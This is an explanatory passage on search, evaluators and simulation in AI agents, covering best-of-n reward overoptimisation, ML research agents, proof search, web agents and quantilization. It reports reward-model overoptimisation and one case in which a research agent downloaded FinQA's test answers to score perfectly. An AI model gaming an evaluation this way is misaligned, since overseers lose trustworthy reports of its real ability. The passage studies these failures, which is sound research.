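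Now suppose that 1% of the possible routes use a ferry, and the evaluator leaves out the hour-long queue at the dock. Ferry routes then look faster than all the others, although they are the slowest. A planner that draws 10 routes at random has about a 10% chance of choosing a ferry route. With 100 routes the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost 100%. In this case a larger search makes a bad choice more likely, and rescoring the chosen route with the same evaluator repeats the error. This is like model exploitation, except that the fault is in the score.

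### Choosing the best of n answers

Language models make it easy to generate many candidates. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a second network called the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so its score only approximates what people prefer.

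In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far this selection can go before it does harm. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers with the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold one. As n increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score could rise to a peak and then fall.

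They described the gold score for best-of-n with the formula

R = d·(α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how much the selection has changed the distribution of answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers, and beyond about 24 million, selection does worse than taking a single random answer. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. The formula summarises experiments with models that are small by present standards, and the gold model was a substitute for people.

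Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why the best number of samples is limited. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy by

C/n + ε·√n

C measures how rarely the language model produces the good answers. If the model gives the one good answer a probability of 1 in 10, C is 10. ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because selection can make any answer up to n times as likely, including a rare one that the reward model badly overrates.

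With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest at about 160 samples, where it is 0.19. At 10 samples and at 10,000 it is above 1, which guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and n can be much larger if the reward model happens to be accurate on unusual answers. But Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n does get worse with large n in some cases, so the second term reflects a real effect. A low average error on ordinary answers therefore doesn't justify a very large search.

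### Research agents that search over programs

Agents that do machine-learning research are a good test of these ideas because researchers can compare the score that guides the search with one the agent never sees. MLE-bench, for example, collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent writes a program that trains a model and makes predictions. The benchmark grades those predictions on hidden test data and awards a medal if they would have placed high enough among the human entries.

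Many of these agents build on a design that *AIDE* (2025) introduced. *MLE-World* (2026) describes its search, which works roughly as follows:

1. Draft a few complete programs and run them.
2. If a program fails, read the error message and try to debug it.
3. Otherwise, take the program with the best validation score, make one change to improve it, and run the new version.
4. When time runs out, submit the program with the best validation score.

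Each state is a program and each action is an edit. The agent runs every program instead of predicting what it would do, so it needs no world model. The evaluator is the validation score, which each program calculates by training on part of the training data and testing itself on the rest.

The search helps a great deal. On the easier competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview model produced a valid submission in 63.6% of attempts on its own and 92.4% with AIDE.

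In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025), Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues studied how well the validation score guides the search. They ran agents for 24 hours on each of 22 competitions, mostly with the language model DeepSeek R1. Their agents used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts, tests on each part in turn and averages the results. As AIDE's search continued, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, but the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

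The researchers then repeated the final choice using test scores, which no real agent would have, and submitted the best-scoring program that each search had found. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, so the searches had often found a better program than the one originally submitted. When the agents also used test scores to guide the search itself, the total gain was 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search and 12.4 for an evolutionary search, and the final choice accounted for all of it. For greedy agents, which always edit the best program so far, the total gain was 15 to 16.6 points, and the final choice accounted for more than 60% of it.

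No agent could recover all of that gain, because some of it is luck. A test set is also finite, so the program with the best test score got that score partly by chance. Toledo and colleagues found that submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and keeping the best test result among them, improved performance by about 10%, though some of that improvement is luck for the same reason.

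### When a better search policy has little effect

Toledo and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated search would help. They kept AIDE's three kinds of edit (draft, debug and improve) and replaced its greedy search with Monte Carlo tree search at three levels of exploration. The medal rates hardly changed. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and sometimes combines two of them, did no better either.

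They then improved the edits. The new prompts ask for simple programs at first and more complex ones later. When the agent drafts or improves a program, it sees only earlier attempts that started from the same point, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, it sees all previous attempts to fix that program, so it is less likely to undo a repair and then make it again. With greedy search, these changes raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing greedy search with tree search then raised it to about 47%.

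A search policy determines which program to edit next. If the language model suggests much the same change to every program, the policy makes little difference, just as a better search could not help the van's planner when the direct road was missing from its list. But noisy scores could also explain why the policy makes little difference, because a search will often explore the wrong branch when the scores don't separate good programs from lucky ones. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the earlier finding, which several of them had helped to produce.

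### Taking the scoring away from the agent

AIRA2 changes how the search scores its programs. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data once and uses the same division for every program:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the data.
- A separate process scores each program on another 10%, which guides the search. The agent sees the score but not the correct answers.
- The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final program, after the search has ended.

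AIRA2 also runs an evolutionary search on eight GPUs at once. Each edit comes from an agent that can run code and inspect the results before submitting a program. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 competitions, three times each, and removed one component at a time. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
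|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Independent attempts, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Edits written in a single step | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

When the agents scored their own programs, they did 15 points worse after 24 hours and nearly 20 points worse after 72. (The paper's text gives differences of 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The extra two days brought no improvement. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4 points, so the small effect of single-step edits could be chance, but the effect of self-scoring is much harder to attribute to chance.

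The researchers also tested whether agents had been overfitting, or adapting their programs to the particular examples in the validation data. If so, choosing the final program with the data that guided the search should have given a much worse result than choosing it with fresh data. The difference was marginal, and the real score kept rising over the 72 hours. They conclude that noise had caused most of the earlier decline. Under the old method, each program could divide the data differently, so a mediocre program could win because its test examples happened to be easy. With one fixed set, easy examples raise every program's score and affect the ranking much less.

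Some errors were systematic. In one competition, a program had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether there would be a tie. The program stored the correct outcomes as words but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the function returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the program predicted. A search that uses this score will never rank another program higher. Running the program again on different data would give another 0.0, so only a scorer outside the program can correct the mistake.

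Hidden scoring does not guarantee that the agent solves the task as intended. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code by hand and found that only six of those results were free of problems. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, including the test answers, and looked up each question. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.78 for the best published system. The scorer correctly counted the right answers, but the researchers wanted to know how well the agent could build a system that answers new questions.

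### Newer agents

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested a recent language model, GLM 5.2, on MLE-bench tasks. In each attempt, the model could explore the data, run code and fix its own errors. They compared four ways to use a 24-hour budget: always continue from the latest program, always continue from the best one, balance the two with the UCB1 rule, or make n independent attempts and choose the best (best-of-n). None was significantly better than another. The largest gap was 2.7 percentile points, between UCB1 and best-of-n, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in favour of best-of-n to 6.6 in favour of UCB1.

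This seems to conflict with AIRA2, where evolution beat independent attempts by nearly 8 points in 24 hours. But the experiments differ in many ways. AIRA2 had eight processors and could run many more programs, which gives a search policy more to choose from. *FML-bench* (2026) offers another possible explanation. On its 18 research tasks, a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do well on tasks with many possible improvements, while broader search tended to do better where improvements were rare.

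Brilliantov and colleagues also compared the submission each agent finally chose with the one that had its best test score. Best-of-n lost 6.8 percentile points by this measure, more than any other strategy. A single agent that worked in one continuous 24-hour session lost only 1.9. The researchers suggest that this agent's scores were easier to compare because it kept using the same validation code. This fits the AIRA2 result, although here the agent kept its validation consistent on its own.

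Running three such sessions in parallel raised the best available result from 69.3 to 71.8, but the result the agents chose rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but they fit the optimizer's curse, since a larger set of candidates contains better programs and also more that score well by luck.

The newest systems still depend on validation scores. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 70.2% of attempts on all 75 competitions, and its system also uses a validation signal to select the final program because the true result is often unavailable while it works. In a run published on a Bespoke Labs benchmark page, Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, tried to speed up a language model on ordinary processors. At one point its best validation score improved while the chosen program's hidden test score fell. One run cannot show how often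 this happens, but it shows that a much stronger model can still make the same mistake.

### When the checker is exact

Selection causes far less trouble when a program can check an answer exactly. Proof assistants such as Lean do this in mathematics. A person or a program writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small, carefully tested program checks every step. Unless that program has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, so making more attempts doesn't increase the risk of accepting a faulty one.

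Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000, and an agent submits attempts until the checker accepts one. If far fewer than one attempt in 1,000 is correct, the accepted answer will probably be wrong.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |

With an exact checker, the chance is 100% in every row, and a hard problem only takes longer.

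Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes advantage of this. It searches for proofs in Lean with a method based on AlphaZero. A state is the set of statements left to prove, and an action is a proof step. Lean calculates the exact result of each step, so it serves as both the world model and the final check. A trained network suggests steps and estimates how promising each state is. Wrong estimates can only waste time or make the search miss a proof, because Lean still has to verify the result.

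At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Some of its proofs took up to three days, while the contestants had two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth problem, and their combined score reached silver-medal level.

People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and Lean cannot check whether a translation keeps the original meaning. Suppose the van's operator wants a proof that a route never takes longer than the 40-minute hill road. Someone writes the saving as 40 − t, where t is the travel time in whole minutes, and asks for a proof that the saving is never negative. If the formal statement uses Lean's natural numbers, which don't include negatives, subtraction stops at zero, so 40 − 95 equals 0. The statement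 is then true for every route, and Lean will accept a proof of it even for the bridge on a day when the trip takes 95 minutes.

A correct translation still leaves the assumptions unchecked. A program can prove from the map's travel times that the direct road takes 38 minutes and that no other route on the map is faster on average. The proof remains valid after roadworks raise the real time to 50 minutes, because it only shows what follows from the map.

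## Whether search and simulation help language-model agents

Few agents have a tool like Lean that can predict and check their steps exactly. When an agent shops online or edits files, a language model may have to propose the actions, predict their results and score the predictions. It can make mistakes in all three, and every extra prediction takes time and money.

### Searching over text, real actions or predictions

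A language model normally writes its reasoning from beginning to end, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) introduced a way to return to an earlier step. The model proposes several possible next steps and rates how promising each partial solution is. A conventional search program then selects which one to continue. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model can label each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the search drops those labelled "impossible".

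One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might start with 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. If it then adds 9 and 13, it has 6 and 22 left, which cannot make 24. The search goes back and tries 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of these puzzles when it reasoned step by step and 74% with the tree search.

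*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) also reports large gains on creative writing and small crosswords, but notes that the method uses a lot of computation. The Game of 24 hardly needs a language model, because there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of three operations and an ordinary program can check them all almost instantly.

Other agents search by taking real actions and observing the results. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) introduced LATS, which does this with Monte Carlo tree search. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a simpler best-first search on test copies of websites, which always continues from the highest-scoring page found so far. To score a page, a language model reads the task, the agent's actions and screenshots of the pages the agent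 has visited. The model writes 20 assessments, and the search uses their average. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the website and repeats the actions that led there.

An agent can also search without acting if it can predict what its actions would do. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced RAP, in which the language model also serves as the world model. In a block-stacking puzzle, the model takes the current arrangement and a move, and predicts the arrangement that would follow, in text. RAP searches over these predicted states with Monte Carlo tree search. According to *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023), the action in a maths problem is a step in a derivation, and the predicted state includes the new conclusions.

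| What the agent searches | What it tries out | How it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text (Tree of Thoughts) | Partial solutions | Continues from earlier text |
| A resettable environment (LATS) | Real clicks or commands | Resets the environment and repeats earlier actions |
| Simulated results (RAP) | Predictions | Discards the prediction |

### A shopping task in WebDreamer

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced, applies simulation to websites. In one of their examples, the agent has to find a product in an online shop, and the language model GPT-4o does the predicting and scoring:

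1. The model proposes several actions and drops any that look irrelevant. Three remain: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box.
2. For each action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
3. It imagines a next action on each predicted page and describes the result of that too, which gives a horizon of two steps.
4. It rates each simulated sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The program averages the ratings over several simulations.
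5. "Electronics" has the highest average, 0.8, so the agent clicks it, reads the real page and starts again.

An average of 0.8 could come from three ratings of 1 and two of 0.5. The agent takes one real action per cycle, however many it simulates.

An agent that searches by taking real actions would have to click each option to see where it leads. This does little harm on a shop's home page, because the agent can go back. But at the checkout, it can only find out what "Place order" does by placing an order, and the browser's back button does not cancel the purchase. An agent that deletes a file to see what happens also cannot get it back unless someone kept a copy. Gu and colleagues point out that a site like Amazon has many actions of this kind, including creating an account and changing privacy settings. Researchers can undo such actions in a test copy of a shop by resetting it, but a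 customer cannot do this on the real site.

Simulation avoids irreversible actions only while the agent is comparing its options. If the model predicts that a button opens a summary page but the button confirms the order, the agent still makes an unwanted purchase when it clicks.

### Gains and costs on websites

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer, set to look one step ahead, with an agent that acted directly on what it saw. On the test copies, they also compared WebDreamer with the best-first search.

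| Test | Tasks | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Search with real actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena (copies of three sites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (real sites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |

Each of WebDreamer's three gains could be due to chance, but together they raise the number of completed tasks from 88 to 118 out of 437. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The search with real actions completed about six more tasks than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, which is too few to show that it is better.

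The running times differ much more. On the three VisualWebArena sites, acting directly took an average of 68 to 88 seconds per task. WebDreamer took two to three times as long, and the search with real actions took 9 to 12 times as long.

The researchers tested whether scoring several candidate actions helps without simulation by having GPT-4o score them directly. This did only slightly better than the direct agent and much worse than the full system. The quality of the predictions also mattered. WebDreamer did no better than the direct agent on two of the three tests when its world model was Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general model. After training on 3.1 million web interactions, the same model came close to GPT-4o on all three.

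WebDreamer's success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell when it looked two or three steps ahead instead of one, though it stayed above the direct agent's. The model often simulated a useful next action even when the predicted page did not offer it. For example, it might predict a list of printers after a click on "Office Products" and then simulate choosing a disk from that list. Every plan then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

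The agent in *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates more general actions. It summarises the page in words, proposes steps such as looking at a flight's price, predicts and scores the results, and then turns the chosen step into clicks. This avoids predicting every small change to the page. The agent succeeded on 32.2% of questions that required searching for flights, compared with 0% for a popular open-source web agent.

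The two agents differ in much more than simulation, so comparing them overstates its effect. Deng and colleagues also tested their design with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in place of simulation, and the version with simulation completed up to 124% more tasks. If the largest gain was on the flight questions, the version without simulation answered about 14% of them, and simulation would account for 18 of the 32 percentage points. All these experiments used models from 2024.

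Search with real actions has improved too. *WebOperator* (2025) reports 54.6% success with GPT-4o on WebArena, another set of test websites. Two earlier tree-search agents, WebPilot and Branch-n-Browse, reached 37.2% and 35.8% with the same language model. WebOperator checks more carefully which actions it can safely undo. All three agents search, so the comparison measures the value of a better search but doesn't include the same agent without search.

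### Facts from experience and rules written by hand

An agent can give its search better information instead of searching more. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2026) describe LWM-Planner, which writes down short facts after each attempt at a task. In a task set on a frozen lake, for instance, it might record where it found a hole. It keeps facts that help predict what happened and uses them when it next proposes actions, simulates their results and scores the new states. The language model needs no further training.

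Holt and colleagues tested the method on versions of the frozen lake, a small survival game and ALFWorld's household tasks. It earned more total reward than ReAct, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions but does no search. It also beat Reflexion, which adds written reflections on past failures, and versions of itself that searched without the facts. The researchers conclude that extra search helps most when it can draw on what the agent has learned about the environment.

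Williams and Nowicki (2026) go further in *GATS* and try to keep the language model out of the search. Their planner first looks for a rule that states what an action requires and changes. If no rule exists, it uses the most common result in its records of past actions. It calls a language model only as a last resort and stores the answer for reuse. On 100 synthetic tasks, GATS made no language-model calls while planning and succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 92% for LATS and 64% for ReAct.

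In a typical task, the agent must get a resource, use it, get a second one, process it and finish. It can also waste the first resource, which makes the goal impossible to reach. The researchers gave GATS an exact rule for every action, and GATS predicted all outcomes from these rules. LATS had to guess the effects of actions using Llama 3.2, a language model from 2024. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that this difference favours GATS.

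The scoring gives GATS a further advantage. Each state scores 10/(d + 1), where d is the number of steps to the goal, or zero if GATS finds no route. A state two steps from the goal scores 3.3. GATS calculates d by searching through the exact rules, so calculating the score already finds any route to the goal. In the published algorithm, the tree search only compares the actions available in the current state. With a budget of one, it examines a single action and takes it, and GATS solves none of the tasks, but a budget of ten lets it examine enough actions to solve them all. A simple baseline that always moved to the state with the best score also succeeded every time.

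The researchers also tested GATS with its records in place of the rules. It again succeeded on every task, but the records came from the same kind of task. A second test of 120 tasks included some labelled "web navigation". These contained rules for steps such as logging in and sending an email, but no web pages. GATS scored 100% here too, against 88.9% for LATS.

Some details of the comparison are also unclear. One table gives 37 language-model calls per task for LATS, while another gives about 60 for the same budget. The printed command for repeating the main experiment uses an option called "mock", which in programming usually means a stand-in for the real component.

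The results support using exact rules where they exist, as game-playing programs that use generated code do. They are much weaker evidence about websites, where nobody has written rules for what every button does. Williams and Nowicki estimate that rules would cover about 60% of predictions in such open settings, but they did not test this.

### How accurate the evaluator must be

A search also depends on its evaluator, and Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured by how much. They had CodeLlama-13B, an early open model, write database queries and short programs for school maths problems. They compared three ways to use an evaluator:

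- Re-ranking: best-of-n selection among complete answers.
- Iterative correction: choose an answer, revise it and repeat.
- Tree search: build the answer one step at a time, and score each step by the best complete answer that the model can write from it.

The researchers first used the correct answers to simulate evaluators of different quality. An evaluator with 80% accuracy gave the true score with probability 0.8 and otherwise reversed it, making a bad answer look good. Tree search consistently did worse than the other two methods when accuracy was 80% or below, and began to beat them at about 90%.

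This is partly because tree search gives a step the highest score among the answers it leads to. Suppose a wrong step leads to five wrong answers. If the evaluator is 80% accurate, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it overrates at least one of them, which is enough to make the step look good. At 90% accuracy, the chance is still 41%. This problem arises once per question in re-ranking, but at every step in tree search.

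Chen and colleagues then measured how often real language models gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. The table shows the result for each model.

| Evaluator | Queries (Spider) | Harder queries (Bird) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

Showing an evaluator the results of running the program raised its accuracy by up to 30.2 percentage points on queries and 8.4 on maths. Even so, tree search barely improved on re-ranking and was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

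These models are several generations old, so the table is weak evidence about today's evaluators. The 90% threshold is also specific to these tasks and this version of tree search. But tree search depends on its evaluator in other settings too. In their survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in maths and coding. They cite typical gains of 10 to 40% in those areas over greedy decoding, in which a model writes one answer, always choosing the most likely next word. But tree search uses far more computation than one greedy answer, so some of that gain might come from making more attempts.

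### Agents with an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found that better predictions may not be enough to make simulation help agents, although poor predictions could explain why it sometimes fails. They gave agents an exact copy of the environment, where the agents could try an action before taking it for real. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Without the copy, GPT-5 completed only 6% of the Sokoban puzzles and averaged 47% over all four tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve.

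Most of the nine models tested, except the GPT-5 models, did worse on average when they had access to the copy. Across all the experiments, some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Larger GPT models used simulation less often than smaller ones. Llama models used it most often but gained little. Telling the agents to simulate every action before taking it did not reliably help either.

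The copy made no prediction errors, so the problem lay in how the agents used it. According to Qian and colleagues, agents have difficulty deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and using it in the next decision. For example, an agent might test only the action it already prefers, or see that a move fails and make it anyway.

This does not contradict the gains from WebDreamer, where a program makes the model simulate every candidate action and then takes the one with the best score. Qian and colleagues left those decisions to the model. A conventional search program with the same exact copy of the environment could find a safe route across a small frozen lake just by trying moves in the copy. The setup may also have put agents that simulated more at a disadvantage, because each simulated action in the published algorithm uses up one of the agent's limited turns, leaving fewer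 for real actions.

The researchers also tested questions about images, with a video model available to generate extra views. Access to the model made almost no difference here, perhaps partly because of errors in the generated images.

### A greedy agent against tree search

Research agents that run their own programs don't need a world model. In the *FML-bench* comparison, a greedy agent called Autoresearch nearly matched the best tree-search agent. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had 100 runs to improve an existing program. The researchers repeated every task three times and measured improvement as a share of the full range between the worst and best possible scores.

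| Agent | Search method | Average improvement | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 58.5% |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score improves | 0.192 | 57.4% |

The agent that used Monte Carlo tree search came last. Only running a program counted towards the limit, so complicated methods were not penalised for extra thinking. Agents that improved early and kept exploring in a consistent direction tended to do best. Neither the variety of solutions an agent tried nor the amount of computation it used was clearly linked to its final result.

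A seventh agent, which started greedily and explored several branches only when its progress stalled, beat the other six. The researchers designed it after studying the others' results, so it still needs a test on new tasks, but its success suggests that an agent may save effort by searching broadly only when it gets stuck.

### Branches that reword the same idea

Identical chess positions are easy to recognise, but a language model can express one idea in hundreds of ways, and an ordinary search program treats each wording as a new branch. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that this wastes much of the search.

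In one example, a search explores three branches of a maths problem. Branch A solves the problem by substitution, and the search has visited it eight times. Branch B uses the same substitution in different words, and branch C uses another method. B and C have one visit each. The next table shows the bonus √(ln(N + 1)/n) for each branch, where N is the total of ten visits and n is the number of visits to that branch.

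| Branch | Bonus with separate counts | Bonus if A and B share their nine visits |
|---|---|---|
| A: substitution | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| B: the same substitution, reworded | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| C: another method | 1.55 | 1.55 |

With separate counts, the search gives exploring B the same priority as exploring C, although it already has plenty of information about B's method. The researchers analyse a simplified problem with one best action and m equally bad wordings of each worse idea. They prove that separate counts eventually cause m times as much loss from bad choices as shared counts do.

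It is hard to tell which branches express the same idea. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from the numbers the language model computes internally as it writes. Each time a set of these numbers appears, the program pairs it with a new list of random coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and a small network learns to predict the flips. After one visit, the network can reproduce the flips exactly, so the average square of its outputs is 1. After n visits, its best prediction is the average of the flips, and the average square falls to about 1/n. An average square of 0.01 therefore suggests about 100 visits. Similar sets of numbers produce similar outputs, so a rewording of a frequently visited branch starts with a high count.

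The researchers tested this learned count on five sets of maths problems. For models trained with learned counts, using them instead of ordinary visit counts when answering raised average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Using learned counts in both training and answering beat ordinary tree search by 5.0 and 4.4 points. These gains are useful for a change to one term of the formula, but both models are small.

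Another solution is to merge similar branches, but this can remove too many. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, studied SSDP, which permanently discards a branch if it too closely resembles another. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, SSDP ran out of branches on almost every problem and answered only 24% correctly. It used about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. A learned count is less drastic because it only lowers a branch's priority, so the search can still return to it.

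Mahila and colleagues also tested a form of Monte Carlo tree search that doesn't merge branches, and it had the opposite problem. On a harder set of maths problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of 3,000 tokens, it finished no answers for 74% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, that share fell to 31%.

### Reasoning trained into the model

A model can also learn to explore alternatives within one long text. Reasoning models write such a text before they answer, and in it they may try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. For the van, a model might write that the bridge takes 47 minutes on average and the direct road 38, then choose the direct road. This requires no search program or stored tree, but the model may leave out the hill road, whereas a search program can ensure that every listed route gets a score.

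DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model this way in 2025, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its researchers also tried to improve the model with Monte Carlo tree search. They divided answers into steps, searched for good answers with the help of a value model, and trained on what they found. They reported that text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves, and that the model could get stuck on poor solutions when they limited the number of branches. They also found it hard to train a value model that could judge each step well, but still thought search could improve answers if a good value model was available.

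Zhang and colleagues cite this attempt, along with other work in which training with trees did about as well as training on groups of separate answers. One failed attempt doesn't rule the method out, though, and Wei and colleagues describe several systems that do train on reasoning found by tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches. Such a model uses computation for search during training and can then answer without searching.

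Researchers have also tried to train the agent to do the simulation itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast and an estimated chance of success before each action. When they added forecasts only in the last stages of training, the model learned to write text that looked like a forecast but predicted poorly. They therefore added an earlier training stage using many recorded tasks, in which each forecast summarised what had happened next.

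A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model when events in its forecast really occurred. It also rewarded accurate confidence with the formula

I − (q − I)²

where q is the estimated chance of success, and I is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.99 when it is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. If it is wrong with only 30% confidence, it loses just 0.09.

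The researchers report better results on web search and maths than with other training methods. Their agent writes only one forecast before each action, whereas WebDreamer compares the predicted results of several actions. Because the agent also chooses the actions that follow, it may be able to earn part of the reward by forecasting events that it can easily bring about.

Developers have said more about how they train reasoning models than about any search their agents do while working. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason before answering, but it showed users only a summary of that reasoning. Deng and colleagues describe commercial web agents such as OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Computer Use and Google DeepMind's Project Mariner as typically using simple ReAct-style reasoning. That is an outside view, and someone who sees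 only an agent's clicks cannot tell whether it compared several simulated results before choosing each one. The products also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer agents may work differently.

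## Ways to optimise less

Search and simulation help an agent get a better score, which does harm if the score leaves out something important. Suppose the van can also take a street past a primary school, which cuts the trip to 33 minutes. Children cross the street at the time of the delivery, and the operator would accept a 20-minute delay to keep the van away from them. The planner should therefore count this route as 53 minutes, but it counts only 33 because nobody put the children's safety into the score.

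A weak planner may avoid the school by luck. Suppose a planner compares the street with the 38-minute direct road, and its time estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The table gives the chance that it sends the van past the school.

| Standard deviation of each estimate's error | Search finds the street half the time | Search always finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32% | 64% |
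| 2 minutes | 48% | 96% |

A better world model and a wider search together triple the chance of the dangerous choice. Neither replanning nor a penalty for unfamiliar states helps, because the model's prediction for this street is correct.

The operator can add school zones to the score, but that fixes only an omission someone has noticed. Several proposals try to limit the harm from unnoticed omissions by changing how the agent uses its score.

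### Stopping at a good enough plan

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for choosing an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. If the operator accepts any trip of up to 40 minutes, the van can take the school street, the direct road or the hill road.

All three routes meet the standard, so the order of the search determines which one the van takes. A planner that examines them in random order picks the school street a third of the time. A* picks it every time, because it returns the fastest route. A planner that starts with the road its drivers use most picks the direct road. A stricter standard can make matters worse. If the route must take less than 35 minutes, only the school street qualifies.

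A satisficing agent might also build or call on a maximiser, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) points out, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a standard. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI.)

One possible reply is to set targets for several quantities at once, as *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) does. A target for noise or for distance from homes might happen to rule out the school street. But targets for time and fuel would not, so the designer still has to think of the right quantities.

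### Sampling from the best trusted plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more definite rule in 2015, which she called quantilization. It needs a trusted distribution, such as the routes that experienced drivers take and how often they take each one. The agent then chooses as follows:

1. Rank the plans in the trusted distribution by score.
2. Keep the best plans, up to a total probability of q.
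3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its trusted probability.

With q = 1 the agent copies the drivers. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring plan that any driver would ever use.

The rule limits the harm from anything the score omits. Let D(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

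Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

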